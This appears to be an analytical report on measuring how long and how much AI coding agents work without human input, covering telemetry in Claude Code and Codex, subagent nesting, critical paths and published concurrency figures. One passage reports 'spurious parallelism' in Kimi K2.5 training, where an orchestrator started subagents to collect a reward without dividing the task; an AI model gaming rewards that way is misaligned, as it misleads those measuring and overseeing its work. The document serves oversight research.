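Under this rule, a run can continue through a pause. One of METR's staff uses a technique that feeds an agent the same file of instructions in a loop. If the loop repeats fifty times overnight, the log may show fifty prompts, but this is all one run because the person gave input only once. Idle time between repetitions counts towards how long the person was absent, but not towards agent-hours.

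OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a Codex setting that sends eligible approval requests to an automatic reviewer instead of the user. That reviewer's approval may be a useful safeguard, but the unsupervised run continues because no person has checked the work.

A person's input may also reach only some of the agents in a run. If the programmer approves one command for the sales-report subagent 20 minutes into the 40-minute run, the longest period without human input is 20 minutes for the run as a whole. But the other two subagents, which ran for 15 and 20 minutes, received no input, and the approval is no evidence that she looked at their work. A log should therefore record which agent received each input, so that an analyst can report the longest unsupervised period for the run and for each agent.

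### What logs need to record

To count this way, an analyst needs identifiers for the run and for each agent's parent, the origin of every message, and the times at which each agent started, stopped and waited. Claude Code and Codex can send such data to an organisation's own monitoring system, but the feature is off by default in both, so there may be little to count unless someone turned it on before the run.

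Both products use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic record is a span, which describes one operation and gives its start and end. A span can have another span as its parent. A trace is a set of spans that share a trace identifier and form a tree, so the format suits agents and subagents.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out common names for the operations and details that agent software should record. The April 2026 version lists nine operations, including invoking an agent, running a tool and invoking a workflow, but none for waiting for a person. Software should include an identifier for the agent where applicable and one for the conversation where available. Recording messages is optional, and the examples show a role such as "user", which leaves the problem of the orchestrator's instruction unsolved.

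These conventions were still in development, so products may follow them differently or not at all. OpenTelemetry's website notice *Moved* directs readers to a new repository for the conventions, so they may also have changed since.

Even with a shared format, an event is counted twice if two agents record it. When an orchestrator starts a subagent, both could log the start, which would raise the count in the example from 70 calls to 73. Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, advises that only the agent that starts the subagent should record the start. The subagent then records its own model requests and tool calls under a separate name.

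#### Claude Code

Claude Code's tracing comes closest to what the count needs, though it was still in beta as of autumn 2026. Each user prompt starts a trace, and a subagent's spans are nested under the parent's call that started it. Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* notes that the full chain of delegation appears as one trace. The spans also identify the subagent and, if another subagent started it, that parent. Another identifier groups all the agents in a dynamic workflow, including any they start.

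Claude Code omits the parent identifier for the main session and also for subagents that the main session started directly. Treating every agent without a parent identifier as a top-level agent would therefore produce four separate runs in the example. Checking the agent's own identifier as well avoids this error. The main session has neither identifier, subagents it started directly have only their own, and deeper subagents have both.

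The chain can also break when an agent starts another copy of Claude Code from the command line. If the new copy runs without a conversation window, it continues the caller's trace and appears in the same tree. An interactive session ignores the caller's trace and starts its own, to avoid joining an unrelated trace by accident. An agent that opens new interactive sessions therefore creates what look like separate runs, each beginning with a "user" prompt. METR warns about this kind of session.

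Some sessions may leave no telemetry. Claude Code doesn't pass its OpenTelemetry export settings to the programs it runs, so a session started from within another session may export nothing unless the user or employer has put those settings in a file that the new session reads. Claude Code also sends its records in batches, so data can be lost if a process ends suddenly. A count from these logs may therefore be too low even if the analyst adds everything up correctly.

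The weakest part is identifying who sent each message. Anthropic says Claude Code logs the same event when someone submits a prompt and when Claude Code starts a turn by itself. None of the details Anthropic lists for the event shows whether a person typed the prompt. Jellyfish Research defines a turn by human input, which is the right boundary, but it used Claude Code's telemetry, so it needed some other way to tell which prompts came from people. An analyst could guess from keyboard activity just before the prompt.

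Token counts are easier. Claude Code adds to its token counter after each request to the model and labels the request as coming from the main agent, a subagent or an auxiliary process. Each request counts once, so the totals are exclusive and can safely be added. The counter records a subagent's type but not its identity, so tokens from two subagents of the same type may be combined in one total.

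#### Codex

As of May 2026, Codex's telemetry was less useful for handling nesting. OpenAI lists events for prompts, permission decisions and tool results. Tool results include a duration, and permission decisions include whether the user or a setting made them. The details shared by all events include a conversation identifier but no parent agent. If each subagent has its own conversation, an analyst with only these details can't tell a subagent from a top-level agent.

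Traces may fill some of this gap. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Observability*, reports that Codex creates one trace per session, with other spans beneath it. Claude Code creates one per prompt. A company that used both products and compared their trace counts would therefore be comparing sessions with prompts, which would make Claude Code look much busier.

The main differences are:

| What the count needs | OpenTelemetry's conventions | Claude Code | Codex |
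|---|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | Conversation, where available | Session, plus a trace for each prompt | Conversation, plus a trace for each session |
| Parent identifier | Parent span | Parent span, plus parent agent in deeper layers | No parent agent in the common event details |
| Origin of messages | Role, such as "user" | No listed detail shows whether a person typed the prompt | Prompt event |
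| Start and end | In each span | In each span | In each span, plus durations for tool results |
| Waiting time | No operation for it | Separate span for permission waits | No event for it among those listed |

In all three, the run identifier and the times are recorded reasonably well, but the origin of messages is not. A field labeling each message's sender as "person", "agent" or "script" would largely solve the turn-boundary problem. The software often has this information when it sends the message, but an analyst may be unable to recover it later.

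### When a provider sees only separate requests

The company that provides the model may see much less of the tree than the person running the agents. An agent that a business builds for itself sends a new request through an application programming interface (API) each time it needs the model to choose a next step. Two requests that reach Anthropic a second apart might come from one agent, from an orchestrator and its subagent, or from two strangers using the same business's product. Anthropic therefore can't reliably group its customers' API requests into sessions, though it can for Claude Code, which it makes itself.

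An agent typically sends the conversation so far with each request, so a provider could perhaps match one agent's requests by their shared text. But a subagent usually starts without its parent's conversation, so this method would not link its requests to the parent's. Privacy is another obstacle, since Anthropic's researchers can't read the underlying data themselves.

OpenDev lets its user choose different models for different kinds of work and give a subagent its own model. The requests from one run could therefore be split among several providers, and no single provider would have all of them.

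Anthropic therefore studied API use one tool call at a time, using a random sample of 998,481 calls. Such data can show what agents do, but not how long a run lasts, how many agents work at once or how deeply they nest. Customers whose agents make more calls also make up more of the sample. If customer i's agents complete nᵢ tasks with an average of cᵢ calls each, that customer's expected share of the sample is nᵢcᵢ divided by the sum of nⱼcⱼ over all customers j.

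The effect can be large. If nine small tasks have 3 calls each and one run like the orchestrator's has 67, the orchestrated run is only one task in ten but supplies 67 of the 94 calls, or about 71% of a random sample of calls. An analyst could correct for this by weighting each call by 1 ÷ c, where c is the number of calls in its task, but the API data don't show which calls belong to the same task.

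Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, but probably a smaller share of the tasks, since Anthropic gives coding work, with its repeated file edits, as an example of what the sample over-represents. The sample is still the right one for questions about actions, such as what proportion of agents' actions can't be undone, because each action should then count equally.

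Even then, the share of calls that are irreversible doesn't determine the share of runs that include one. Anthropic found that 0.8% of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If every call had that chance independently of the others, about 42% of 67-call runs would include at least one irreversible action. The sample is also consistent with such actions being concentrated in a few customers' agents, in which case the proportion could be far lower.

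Here too, it can be hard to tell where a message came from. Anthropic had Claude judge whether each tool call had a human in the loop, and Claude found one for 73% of calls. Anthropic checked these judgments by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it found no human, but sometimes found one where there was none. For instance, an agent moderating a website may process a message from a person who isn't directing it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Subagents could add to the error, because an orchestrator's instruction can also read like a request from a person.

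Trace identifiers could help providers link requests without reading them. When tracing is on and Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic's API, each request to the model already carries an identifier, which Anthropic uses to match records on the user's computer with records on its own servers. Other businesses could add similar identifiers to their agents' requests, but they would have to choose to do so and make sure every subagent received the identifier too. Even a complete set would show only which requests belong together, so the provider would still need to know which messages came from people.

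## Why can runs get shorter while agents do more unsupervised work?

A run gets shorter when agents do parts of it at the same time, even if the total work grows. Specialists in parallel computing, where many processors share a job, describe this with two quantities. Total work is the combined time all the processors spend on the job. The critical path is the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another, and it sets the shortest possible elapsed time, however many processors there are. Both quantities also apply to agents, whose total work is their combined active time, measured in agent-hours.

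### A 60-minute job in 25 minutes

Suppose one agent would need 60 minutes to move the online shop's code to a new version of a software library. The programmer instead gives the job to an orchestrator, which plans for 5 minutes, starts four subagents that each do a quarter of the work in 15 minutes, and spends 5 minutes merging their results.

- Elapsed time: 5 + 15 + 5 = 25 minutes
- Total work: 5 + (4 × 15) + 5 = 70 agent-minutes

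The programmer gets the result 35 minutes sooner, but the agents do 10 more minutes of work, because an agent working alone wouldn't have needed the planning or the merging. (The total leaves out the 15 minutes in which the orchestrator only waited.)

Adding subagents shortens the run further, but by less and less:

| Subagents | Elapsed time | Total work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | 60 agent-minutes |
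| 2 | 40 minutes | 70 agent-minutes |
| 4 | 25 minutes | 70 agent-minutes |
| 12 | 15 minutes | 70 agent-minutes |
| 60 | 11 minutes | 70 agent-minutes |

With k subagents, the run takes 10 + 60 ÷ k minutes, so it can never take less than the 10 minutes of planning and merging.

These figures assume that the parts are equally long. If one of four parts takes 30 minutes and the others take 10 each, total work is still 70 agent-minutes, but the run takes 40 minutes because the merge must wait for the slowest subagent. A limit on how many agents can run at once can also lengthen the run. If total work is W, the critical path is S and at most p agents can be active at once, elapsed time is at least the larger of W ÷ p and S. With four subagents but only two active at a time, the job takes at least 70 ÷ 2 = 35 minutes. It takes 40 because the orchestrator works alone while it plans and merges.

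People may respond to faster runs by asking for more work. Suppose the programmer gives the orchestrator a job three times as large, and it uses twelve subagents. If planning and merging take no longer than before, the run still takes 25 minutes, but total work is 190 agent-minutes. Compared with the single agent's run, the time without human input has fallen by more than half, while unsupervised work has more than tripled.

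A faster model can shorten a run by about as much, but it lowers total work instead of raising it. Anthropic's "fast mode" for its Opus 4.6 model produces output 2.5 times faster. If producing output took up the whole hour, fast mode would cut the original job to 24 minutes and total work to 24 agent-minutes, not 70. Someone who knows only that runs fell from an hour to about 25 minutes can't tell whether total work rose or fell.

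Splitting a job can also make a run longer. *SquidAgent* (2026) describes a method for deciding when agents should work in parallel. To the slowest worker's time, it adds time for re-exploration and alignment. Re-exploration covers the orchestrator's planning and the time each worker spends rediscovering what the others also need to know, and alignment means fixing conflicts between results that the workers produced separately. The method splits the work only if it expects the total to be less than the time needed to do the parts in sequence. Suppose each of the four subagents first needs 10 minutes to learn how the shop's code fits together, and merging their conflicting changes takes 35 minutes. The run then takes 5 + 25 + 35 = 65 minutes, which is longer than one agent would have needed, and uses 140 agent-minutes.

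### Turn durations in Claude Code

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic measured the length of turns in interactive Claude Code sessions. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

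The rise was smooth across model releases. If better models were the only cause, we would expect a jump at each release. Anthropic therefore suggests that experienced users also came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product improved.

The 99.9th percentile declined somewhat from mid-January, and the study puts it at about 42 minutes. The newsletter Latent Space saw a rebound in the chart with the release of Opus 4.6. Anthropic offers two possible reasons for the decline: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks.

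New users could lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length even if existing users didn't change their habits. Suppose existing users start a million turns a day, and 1,000 of these last more than 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If new users add another million turns, all of them short, the same 1,000 long turns are now one in 2,000. The 99.9th percentile falls below 45 minutes, although the agents are doing more work in total.

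Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy. Subagents and more capable models tend to shorten turns, while more ambitious tasks tend to lengthen them, and the study measures only the net effect.

The series is good evidence of how long people leave a session to run, but a long turn may include some approvals, because the study doesn't list permission requests among the events that end a turn.

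But the series doesn't measure how much work agents did without supervision. A 30-minute turn counts the same whether one agent worked or twenty did. Two sessions that one person runs side by side appear as two unrelated turns. Percentiles also don't show how many turns there were, which matters for a product whose user base doubled in about a month.

The series is also hard to compare with what models can do. Anthropic compares its 42 minutes with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete, half of the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. It acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable, but still suggests that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. That may be true, but the gap is weak evidence for it, because an agent might finish a five-hour human task well within 42 minutes, especially if it has subagents.

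Jellyfish Research found longer extreme turns in companies' Claude Code telemetry from spring 2026. The median turn was 1 minute and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. Its users and method both differed from Anthropic's, so this doesn't show that the longest turns doubled after January. Jellyfish counts the minutes from a turn's start to its end and adds one, so it never records a turn as shorter than 1 minute. Its median is therefore consistent with Anthropic's 45 seconds.

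The 94 minutes also include idle time. In a small sample of the longest runs, Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and its tests to finish, and another that was running a scheduled check every 10 minutes. Turns above the 99.9th percentile in length averaged about 20 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as those below the 90th. But they lasted at least 94 times as long as the median turn, so output probably grew more slowly than elapsed time.

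### "Critical steps" in Kimi K2.5

It's also possible to measure the critical path in steps instead of minutes. Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses such a measure for the model's "Agent Swarm", in which the model acts as an orchestrator. The team treats a run as a series of stages. In each stage, the orchestrator either makes an ordinary tool call or starts a group of subagents that work in parallel. The length of the stage is the orchestrator's own steps, usually one, plus the steps of the subagent that takes the most:

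Critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + longest subagent's steps)

In the earlier search for date errors, the orchestrator made 7 ordinary calls and started three subagents, which made 20, 15 and 25 calls. If starting the group counts as one step, the run has 7 + 1 + 25 = 33 critical steps. If the orchestrator had run the subagents one after another, the run would have had 7 + 3 + 60 = 70.

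A fourth subagent that repeated ten of the others' searches would increase the total number of calls but leave the critical steps at 33. Splitting the 25-call part between two subagents, with 13 and 12 calls, would reduce the critical steps to 28, because the longest branch would then have 20 calls. Kimi Team limited critical steps rather than total steps because the orchestrator gains little from extra subagents unless they shorten the longest branch.

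Kimi Team also had to deal with two opposite failures in training. In "serial collapse", the orchestrator reverts to working as a single agent, so the team rewarded it for starting subagents. But that reward encourages "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator starts many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully. The team therefore also rewarded subtasks that the subagents finished, and gradually reduced both rewards to zero so that only the quality of the result counted. Spurious parallelism can mislead anyone who measures agent use, because it raises concurrency and total work without getting more done.

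When Kimi announced the model, it said the swarm could use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls, and could finish tasks up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. The technical report also gives the 4.5 figure. On WideSearch, which tests gathering many pieces of information from the web, the swarm reached target scores 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. The advantage was larger for higher targets. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to over 7 times a common baseline, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times.

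It isn't entirely clear what the range of 3 to 4.5 measures. Kimi's announcement describes it as a reduction in critical steps, and Kimi Team's report as a reduction in execution time. The two reductions are equal only if the average step takes equally long in both arrangements, because reading a file and running an hour of tests each count as one step. The announcement also mentions an 80% reduction in runtime in internal evaluations, which would be a fivefold speed-up and so presumably comes from different tasks.

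The maximums are a poor guide to how deep a run goes. If 100 subagents shared 1,500 calls equally and all worked at once, the longest branch would have only 15 calls. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that Kimi's product materials for the next version, K2.6, give maximums of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. A run that reached both would average about 13 steps per subagent, so its average branch would be slightly shorter even though the maximum number of subagents tripled.

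### Time saved and tokens used

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) is an early account of the benefits and drawbacks of running agents in parallel. A lead agent started three to five subagents at once, and each of them used three or more tools at once. These two changes cut research time for complex queries by up to 90%. That is a speed-up of up to ten times, more than five subagents could have achieved if each had used one tool at a time. The lead agent waited for each group of subagents to finish, so one slow search could hold up the whole system.

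In Anthropic's data, agents used about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many as chats, or nearly 4 times as many as agents in general. People may well have given the multi-agent systems larger jobs, so the last ratio doesn't measure how many extra tokens it takes to split a given job.

Some of the extra tokens improved the answers. The multi-agent system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test, and Anthropic thought such systems worked mainly because they used enough tokens on the problem. The system also wasted tokens. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple queries, and two subagents did the same research on supply chains because their instructions were vague.

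These results are from mid-2025 and concern research. Anthropic thought at the time that most coding tasks had fewer parts that agents could do in parallel than research does, so we shouldn't assume that subagents shorten Claude Code's turns by close to 90%.

More recent tests suggest that parallel agents can save time without using more tokens. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) tested ParaGUI, in which a planner directs up to five workers that operate software through its graphical interface. ParaGUI completed 46.4% of 233 tasks, compared with 33.5% for the best single agent, and used about half as many critical-path steps and less than half as many tokens.

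When the single agent used Seed-1.8, the same model as ParaGUI's workers, however, working in parallel mostly raised the success rate rather than shortening runs. ParaGUI's success rate was 18.5 percentage points higher, but it took a similar number of steps. When the outcomes were the same, it used more tokens and didn't consistently save steps.

In principle, parallel agents can use fewer tokens because each has a shorter conversation to reread at every step. If each step adds a page, one agent that takes 60 steps reads 1 + 2 + … + 60 = 1,830 pages. Four agents taking 15 steps each would read 4 × 120 = 480 pages in total. Planning, merging and reading the same files several times reduce this saving.

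Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems of eight kinds. They measured how many subagents ran at once on average, and how much time the parallel work saved compared with doing it in sequence. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Gao and colleagues attribute the differences to how well the orchestrators avoided unnecessary waiting and repeated work. Higher spending also didn't reliably improve results on five of the eight kinds of problem.

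Their orchestrators couldn't use tools or solve problems themselves, so they had to delegate even where it made little sense. This makes the results more useful for comparing orchestrators than for estimating how much time delegation saves in ordinary use. Still, they are a good reason not to infer time saved from concurrency.

### Which measure answers which question?

Elapsed time, total work and the critical path can give very different impressions of the same run. Take the search for date errors, and an agent that makes 5 calls in 5 minutes, waits three hours for a build on another system, and then makes one last call:

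| Question | Measure | Search for date errors | Waiting for a build |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long was the person out of the loop? | Elapsed time | 40 minutes | Just over 3 hours |
| How much did the agents do in that time? | Total work | 75 agent-minutes | About 5 agent-minutes, if waiting doesn't count |
| How deep was the longest chain of decisions? | Critical path, in steps | 33 steps | 6 steps |

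The agent that waited would stand out in a series of turn durations, but the shorter run included far more unsupervised work. Counting steps gives only a rough count of decisions, since an agent may settle the design of a payment system in one call and just open a file in another.

The depth of the chain matters because each decision can build on earlier mistakes. If the subagent that handles the sales reports misreads a file in its first call, the error can affect its other 24 calls and the final merge, but not the work on the invoices. A shorter chain doesn't leave fewer opportunities for error, because each of the 67 calls that do the work can go wrong whether one agent makes them all or four agents share them. An error in the orchestrator's plan can also affect all three subagents.

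## How many agents do people run at once?

Most people who use coding agents run one or two at a time. The minority who run more is much larger inside AI companies. The most detailed figures come from a June 2026 study of Codex by Johnston and colleagues, which found that about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once during a week, compared with only about one in nine OpenAI workers.

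### Codex users in June 2026

The study divides people into three populations. Individual users have personal plans, from the free one up to Pro. Organisational users have Business or Enterprise plans. OpenAI's own workers are the third population. For the week before 11 June 2026, the study gives each user's peak concurrency:

| Peak during the week | Individual | Organisational | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
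| One agent | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Two or more agents | 36.1% | 32.6% | 89.3% |

Most of the outside users who ran agents in parallel peaked at two, so less than about 18% of individual users and 16% of organisational users reached three or more. Johnston and colleagues put the share at more than 10% for users as a whole. At OpenAI, 28.6% of workers reached five or more, and another 60.7% peaked at two, three or four. The share of OpenAI's workers who reached five agents was therefore larger than the share of outside users who reached three.

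The gap is even wider if we include people who don't use Codex. Fewer than 1% of the individual users active on ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of organisational users and almost all OpenAI workers. People who ran agents in parallel that week therefore made up less than 0.4% of individual users of either product, and at most about 6% of organisational users.

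This may also be why individual users ran agents in parallel slightly more often than organisational users. Someone who seeks out Codex on a personal plan is probably an enthusiast, while an employee may have it because her employer bought it.

The study's 30-second minimum excludes accidental overlaps but also misses people who switch quickly between agents. If two turns last 45 seconds each, about the median in Claude Code, they count as concurrent only if the second starts within 15 seconds of the first. But someone whose agent is busy with an hour-long job reaches a peak of two by giving another agent almost any task. The rule therefore probably lowers the shares most among people who give agents short tasks.

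Johnston and colleagues don't say whether they counted subagents. They describe threads that users start and manage, and their measure of runtime covers turns that users "initiate", which suggests they left subagents out. If they included subagents, a person who asked Codex for a review on six points, with one subagent for each, would have a peak of at least six from a single request.

All six authors are affiliated with OpenAI, and the professors from Columbia and Wharton contributed as paid contractors. The Next Web points out that every statistic in the study comes from a company with a financial incentive to promote the product. That is a good reason to be careful with its growth figures. The concurrency result is less suspect because it shows that most customers don't use a feature OpenAI promotes.

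A count of concurrent agents doesn't measure how much work a person delegates, because someone who runs one agent at a time may delegate nearly everything to it. Johnston and colleagues therefore go further than the data when they contrast OpenAI's workers, who oversee teams of agents, with most outside users, who they think still do most of the work themselves.

They also suggest that agent use at OpenAI shows what use may look like elsewhere once there are fewer barriers. OpenAI's workers know the models well, receive training and have no usage limits. Some of this may not spread. Many employers, for instance, wouldn't pay for every employee to match the median OpenAI researcher, whose use costs more than $600 a day.

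### Hours of agent turns in a day

The study also found that on Thursday 11 June, the median OpenAI worker had Codex turns running for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours in an average day, 28 times as much, and it had risen by nearly 88% since 7 April. OpenAI wrote in an accompanying post that by June, users at that percentile regularly generated more than 60 hours a day across several parallel agents.

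Runtimes outside OpenAI were much lower. Their 99th percentile also grew more slowly, rising by about 25% for organisational users and 50% for individual users over the study period.

To get a user's total, Johnston and colleagues add up the time that each completed request to the model took, plus any gap of up to 30 minutes before the next response. Each of their choices affects the result:

| Choice | Effect on the result |
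|---|---|
| Adding up overlapping turns | Raises the totals of people who run agents in parallel |
| Keeping gaps of up to 30 minutes | Raises the total, because short waits for a test or a person count as activity |
| Removing longer gaps | Lowers the total, even if the agent was waiting for a long build it had started |
| Excluding batch runs, which a script starts | Lowers the total and leaves out work that people may watch very little |
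| Assigning each turn to the day it began | Moves hours from one day to another |
| Leaving out people who were inactive that day | Raises the median |

The 30-minute limit makes a big difference to agents that mostly wait. Suppose one agent checks a training run every 25 minutes for eight hours, and another checks it every 35 minutes. The first adds about eight hours to its user's total, while the second adds only the few minutes its checks take, although the two agents did almost the same thing. An agent that waits 25 minutes for a person's permission can also count as active throughout.

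Dividing the 71 hours by 24 gives an average of about three agents running around the clock, which is a reasonable estimate for the heaviest users but not a strict minimum. Under the rule about days, a single agent that started on Monday and ran until Wednesday night would add all its hours to Monday's total, even though only one agent was running. Such long runs are probably rare, though, and OpenAI attributes the hours to several agents. If the same people reach these totals every day, the hours that spill over from one day to the next also even out.

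As with concurrency, it isn't clear whether the totals include subagents. If they do, one orchestrator with ten subagents could reach 71 hours in a working day.

### Claude Code users at companies

Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* reports a similar pattern for Claude Code. Over a 30-day window, 84% of users peaked at one or two agents, 11.4% at three and 4.7% at four or more.

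The data consist of about 19 million rows of active time, but Jellyfish Research doesn't report the number of users or the dates covered. Its parent company, Jellyfish, sells software that companies use to track their engineers' work, including their use of AI tools. The users presumably work for Jellyfish's customers, so they may not be typical of Claude Code users.

Jellyfish also has an interest in the conclusion that companies will need new tools to monitor and coordinate many agents. But the distribution doesn't obviously serve that interest, and Jellyfish Research was surprised to find so few users running three or four agents.

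Here an agent means one Claude Code session, so subagents inside a session are not counted separately. The orchestrator and three subagents that the programmer at the online shop used to look for date errors would count as one agent.

At least 82% of outside Codex users also peaked at one or two agents, so two companies that measured different products got similar results. But Jellyfish Research used a longer window, which should have produced more people with high peaks. It didn't, which suggests that these Claude Code users ran fewer agents in parallel in a typical week than Codex users did. The difference may come from the dates, because parallel use was growing quickly in 2026, or from the choice of companies.

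The distribution also depends on how much people use the tool. Users who never ran more than one agent had a median of 0.7 active hours in the 30 days, compared with 32.5 hours for users who peaked at four or more. Someone who uses Claude Code for 42 minutes in a month has little chance to run two agents at once. If Jellyfish Research had left out people who barely used the tool, the share with high peaks would have been larger.

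The same imbalance weakens another of its findings, that people who run several agents are more productive per hour. The median user with a peak of four or more agents at once made 2.3 commits per hour, while the median user with a peak of one made no commits all month. The comparison is largely between regular users and people who tried the tool briefly, so it can't show whether running agents in parallel helps.

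Jellyfish Research also sorted companies by their typical user's peak. The peak was one agent in 39.4% of companies and usually two in 58.1%. Another 2.5% reached the "Fleet+" stage, which Jellyfish Research defines as a median peak above six. These shares add up to 100%, which leaves no companies in the stage it defines for peaks between three and six, so the 2.5% may include both stages.

### Agents inside OpenAI and Anthropic

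In its September 2026 post on research acceleration, OpenAI charts how many of its researchers run four or more agents at once and reports that the number is increasing. The chart uses daily peaks and counts both subagents and the agents that researchers start directly.

A person may be counted as running four agents after starting only one. If one of the researchers ran the search for date errors, she would start one agent, which would then start three more. She would count as a highly concurrent user only if the orchestrator counts as running while it waits for its subagents, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether it counts waiting orchestrators. A rise in the number could mean that researchers are managing more agents themselves, or that each agent delegates more often.

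Anthropic published a much larger figure on 17 September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* gives the same number, and Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives it as over 30,000.

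This is a total for a platform, so it can't be compared with a peak per person. The average per person depends on how many people used the platform. It would be 10 agents with 3,000 users and 5 with 6,000. In either case, a small group could have run most of the agents. It is also unclear from the three accounts whether the total includes subagents or agents that are waiting.

If about 30,000 agents ran day and night at Anthropic, they produced 720,000 agent-hours a day, or 90,000 agent-workdays by OpenAI's eight-hour measure. At OpenAI's August ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, that would take about 29,000 researchers, far more people than Anthropic employs. Anthropic's staff may run many more agents per person than OpenAI's researchers do, but it seems at least as likely that the companies count differently. For instance, Anthropic might include subagents or idle agents that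 OpenAI leaves out.

Another of Anthropic's figures gives a rough check on whether these agents were idle. Mint reports that a monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from these 30,000 agents, each agent made about 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. That pace is plausible for a working agent that sometimes waits for a test, so forgotten sessions probably don't make up most of the total. But the check is weak, because a "decision" may be smaller than a tool call and some decisions may have come from other platforms.

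### Why the published figures differ

OpenAI published another figure for parallel use in June, nine days before the end of the week that the Codex study covers. In OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026), roughly 50% of Codex users have more than one task running simultaneously at some point during the day. The main sources compare as follows:

| Source | Population | Date and window | Measure | Subagents | Result |
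|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and colleagues | Individual and organisational Codex users | Week before 11 June 2026 | Peak per person | Not stated | 36.1% and 32.6% ran two or more |
| Johnston and colleagues | OpenAI workers | Week before 11 June 2026 | Peak per person | Not stated | 89.3% ran two or more; 28.6% ran five or more |
| OpenAI, June report | Codex users | One day, around June 2026 | Peak per person | Not stated | Roughly 50% ran two or more |
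| Jellyfish Research | Claude Code users at companies | 30 days, dates not given | Peak per person | Not visible | 16.1% ran three or more |
| OpenAI, September post | OpenAI researchers | Single days in 2026 | Peak per person | Included | Growing number ran four or more |
| Anthropic, as reported by Mint | Agents on one internal platform | August 2026 | Total at any one time | Not stated | About 30,000 |

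The same person can get very different counts in these sources. Suppose the programmer runs the orchestrator and its three subagents on Monday, three top-level agents that overlap for half an hour on Thursday, and a single agent on the other days. If subagents don't count, her peak for the week is three, and she runs agents in parallel on one day in five. Counting subagents raises that to two days in five and makes her peak three or four, depending on whether the waiting orchestrator counts. A snapshot at a random moment in the week would most likely show one agent or none.

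The length of the window can have an even larger effect. If someone has a 15% chance of running two agents at once on any working day, and the days are independent, the chance of doing so at least once is 56% in a five-day week and 97% in a month with 21 working days. Published figures should differ by less than this because real habits are more regular, and people who never run agents in parallel won't be counted however long the window is.

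OpenAI's two June figures look contradictory. The daily share is roughly 50% and the weekly share is about a third, but we would expect the weekly share to be higher.

Both figures can be right if they have different denominators. Suppose 30 of 100 Codex users use it every working day and always run two agents, while the other 70 use it two working days a week and run only one. Over the week, 30% of users run agents in parallel. On an average working day, though, only 58 people are active, and the 30 heavy users are 52% of them. The June report doesn't specify its denominator, but users active on that day would be a natural choice. It also doesn't state how long agents must overlap to count as parallel, and it may count subagents or scheduled tasks that the Codex study leaves out.

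The denominator can't explain a third figure. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026), which draws on an advance copy of the same June report, puts the daily share at more than 60%, up from less than half in mid-April. The published report puts it at roughly 50%, up from less than one third. OpenAI may have revised its numbers after sharing the report with Axios, but neither text explains the difference. Axios later corrected its figure for the growth in Codex users but didn't change this one. OpenAI's announcement, *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), reports that parallel use is increasing but gives no number.

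The published 50% is the better figure to quote for a single day, but the Codex study's weekly shares are more useful for most purposes because the study defines concurrency and separates OpenAI's workers from everyone else. The June report and Axios both report that parallel use rose quickly in the seven weeks after mid-April, so any of these shares may soon be out of date.

### Peaks and typical hours

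Running many agents at once was far more common at OpenAI than elsewhere. Johnston and colleagues used one rule for all three populations in the same week, so differences in method can't explain the whole gap. We have no comparable figures for other AI companies, although Anthropic's 30,000 agents suggest that its staff also use them heavily.

In absolute numbers, however, most people who run several agents work outside OpenAI. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June. If more than 10% of them ran three or more agents at some point each week, that is over half a million people, many times OpenAI's workforce. An employer outside the AI industry could easily have a few such people even if most of its staff never open a coding agent.

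Even these people may rarely have many agents at work, because a brief overlap can set a peak. Across all the companies Jellyfish Research studied, only 6.1% of more than 7 million active minutes involved more than one agent. Users who had at some point run four or more agents at once still spent over 80% of their active time with one agent, 13.8% with two and 3.9% with four or more. If we count "four or more" as four, their mean concurrency was about 1.3. In companies at the Fleet+ stage, several agents were active for 14% of the time.

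Jellyfish Research offers two explanations. People may struggle to attend to more than one or two agents, or they may leave some agents to work in the background. It admits that its data can't confirm either. The data also can't rule out the simpler explanation that many people don't often have two pieces of work ready to delegate at once. And because the data don't show subagents, some of the time counted as a "single agent" may have included several subagents at work.

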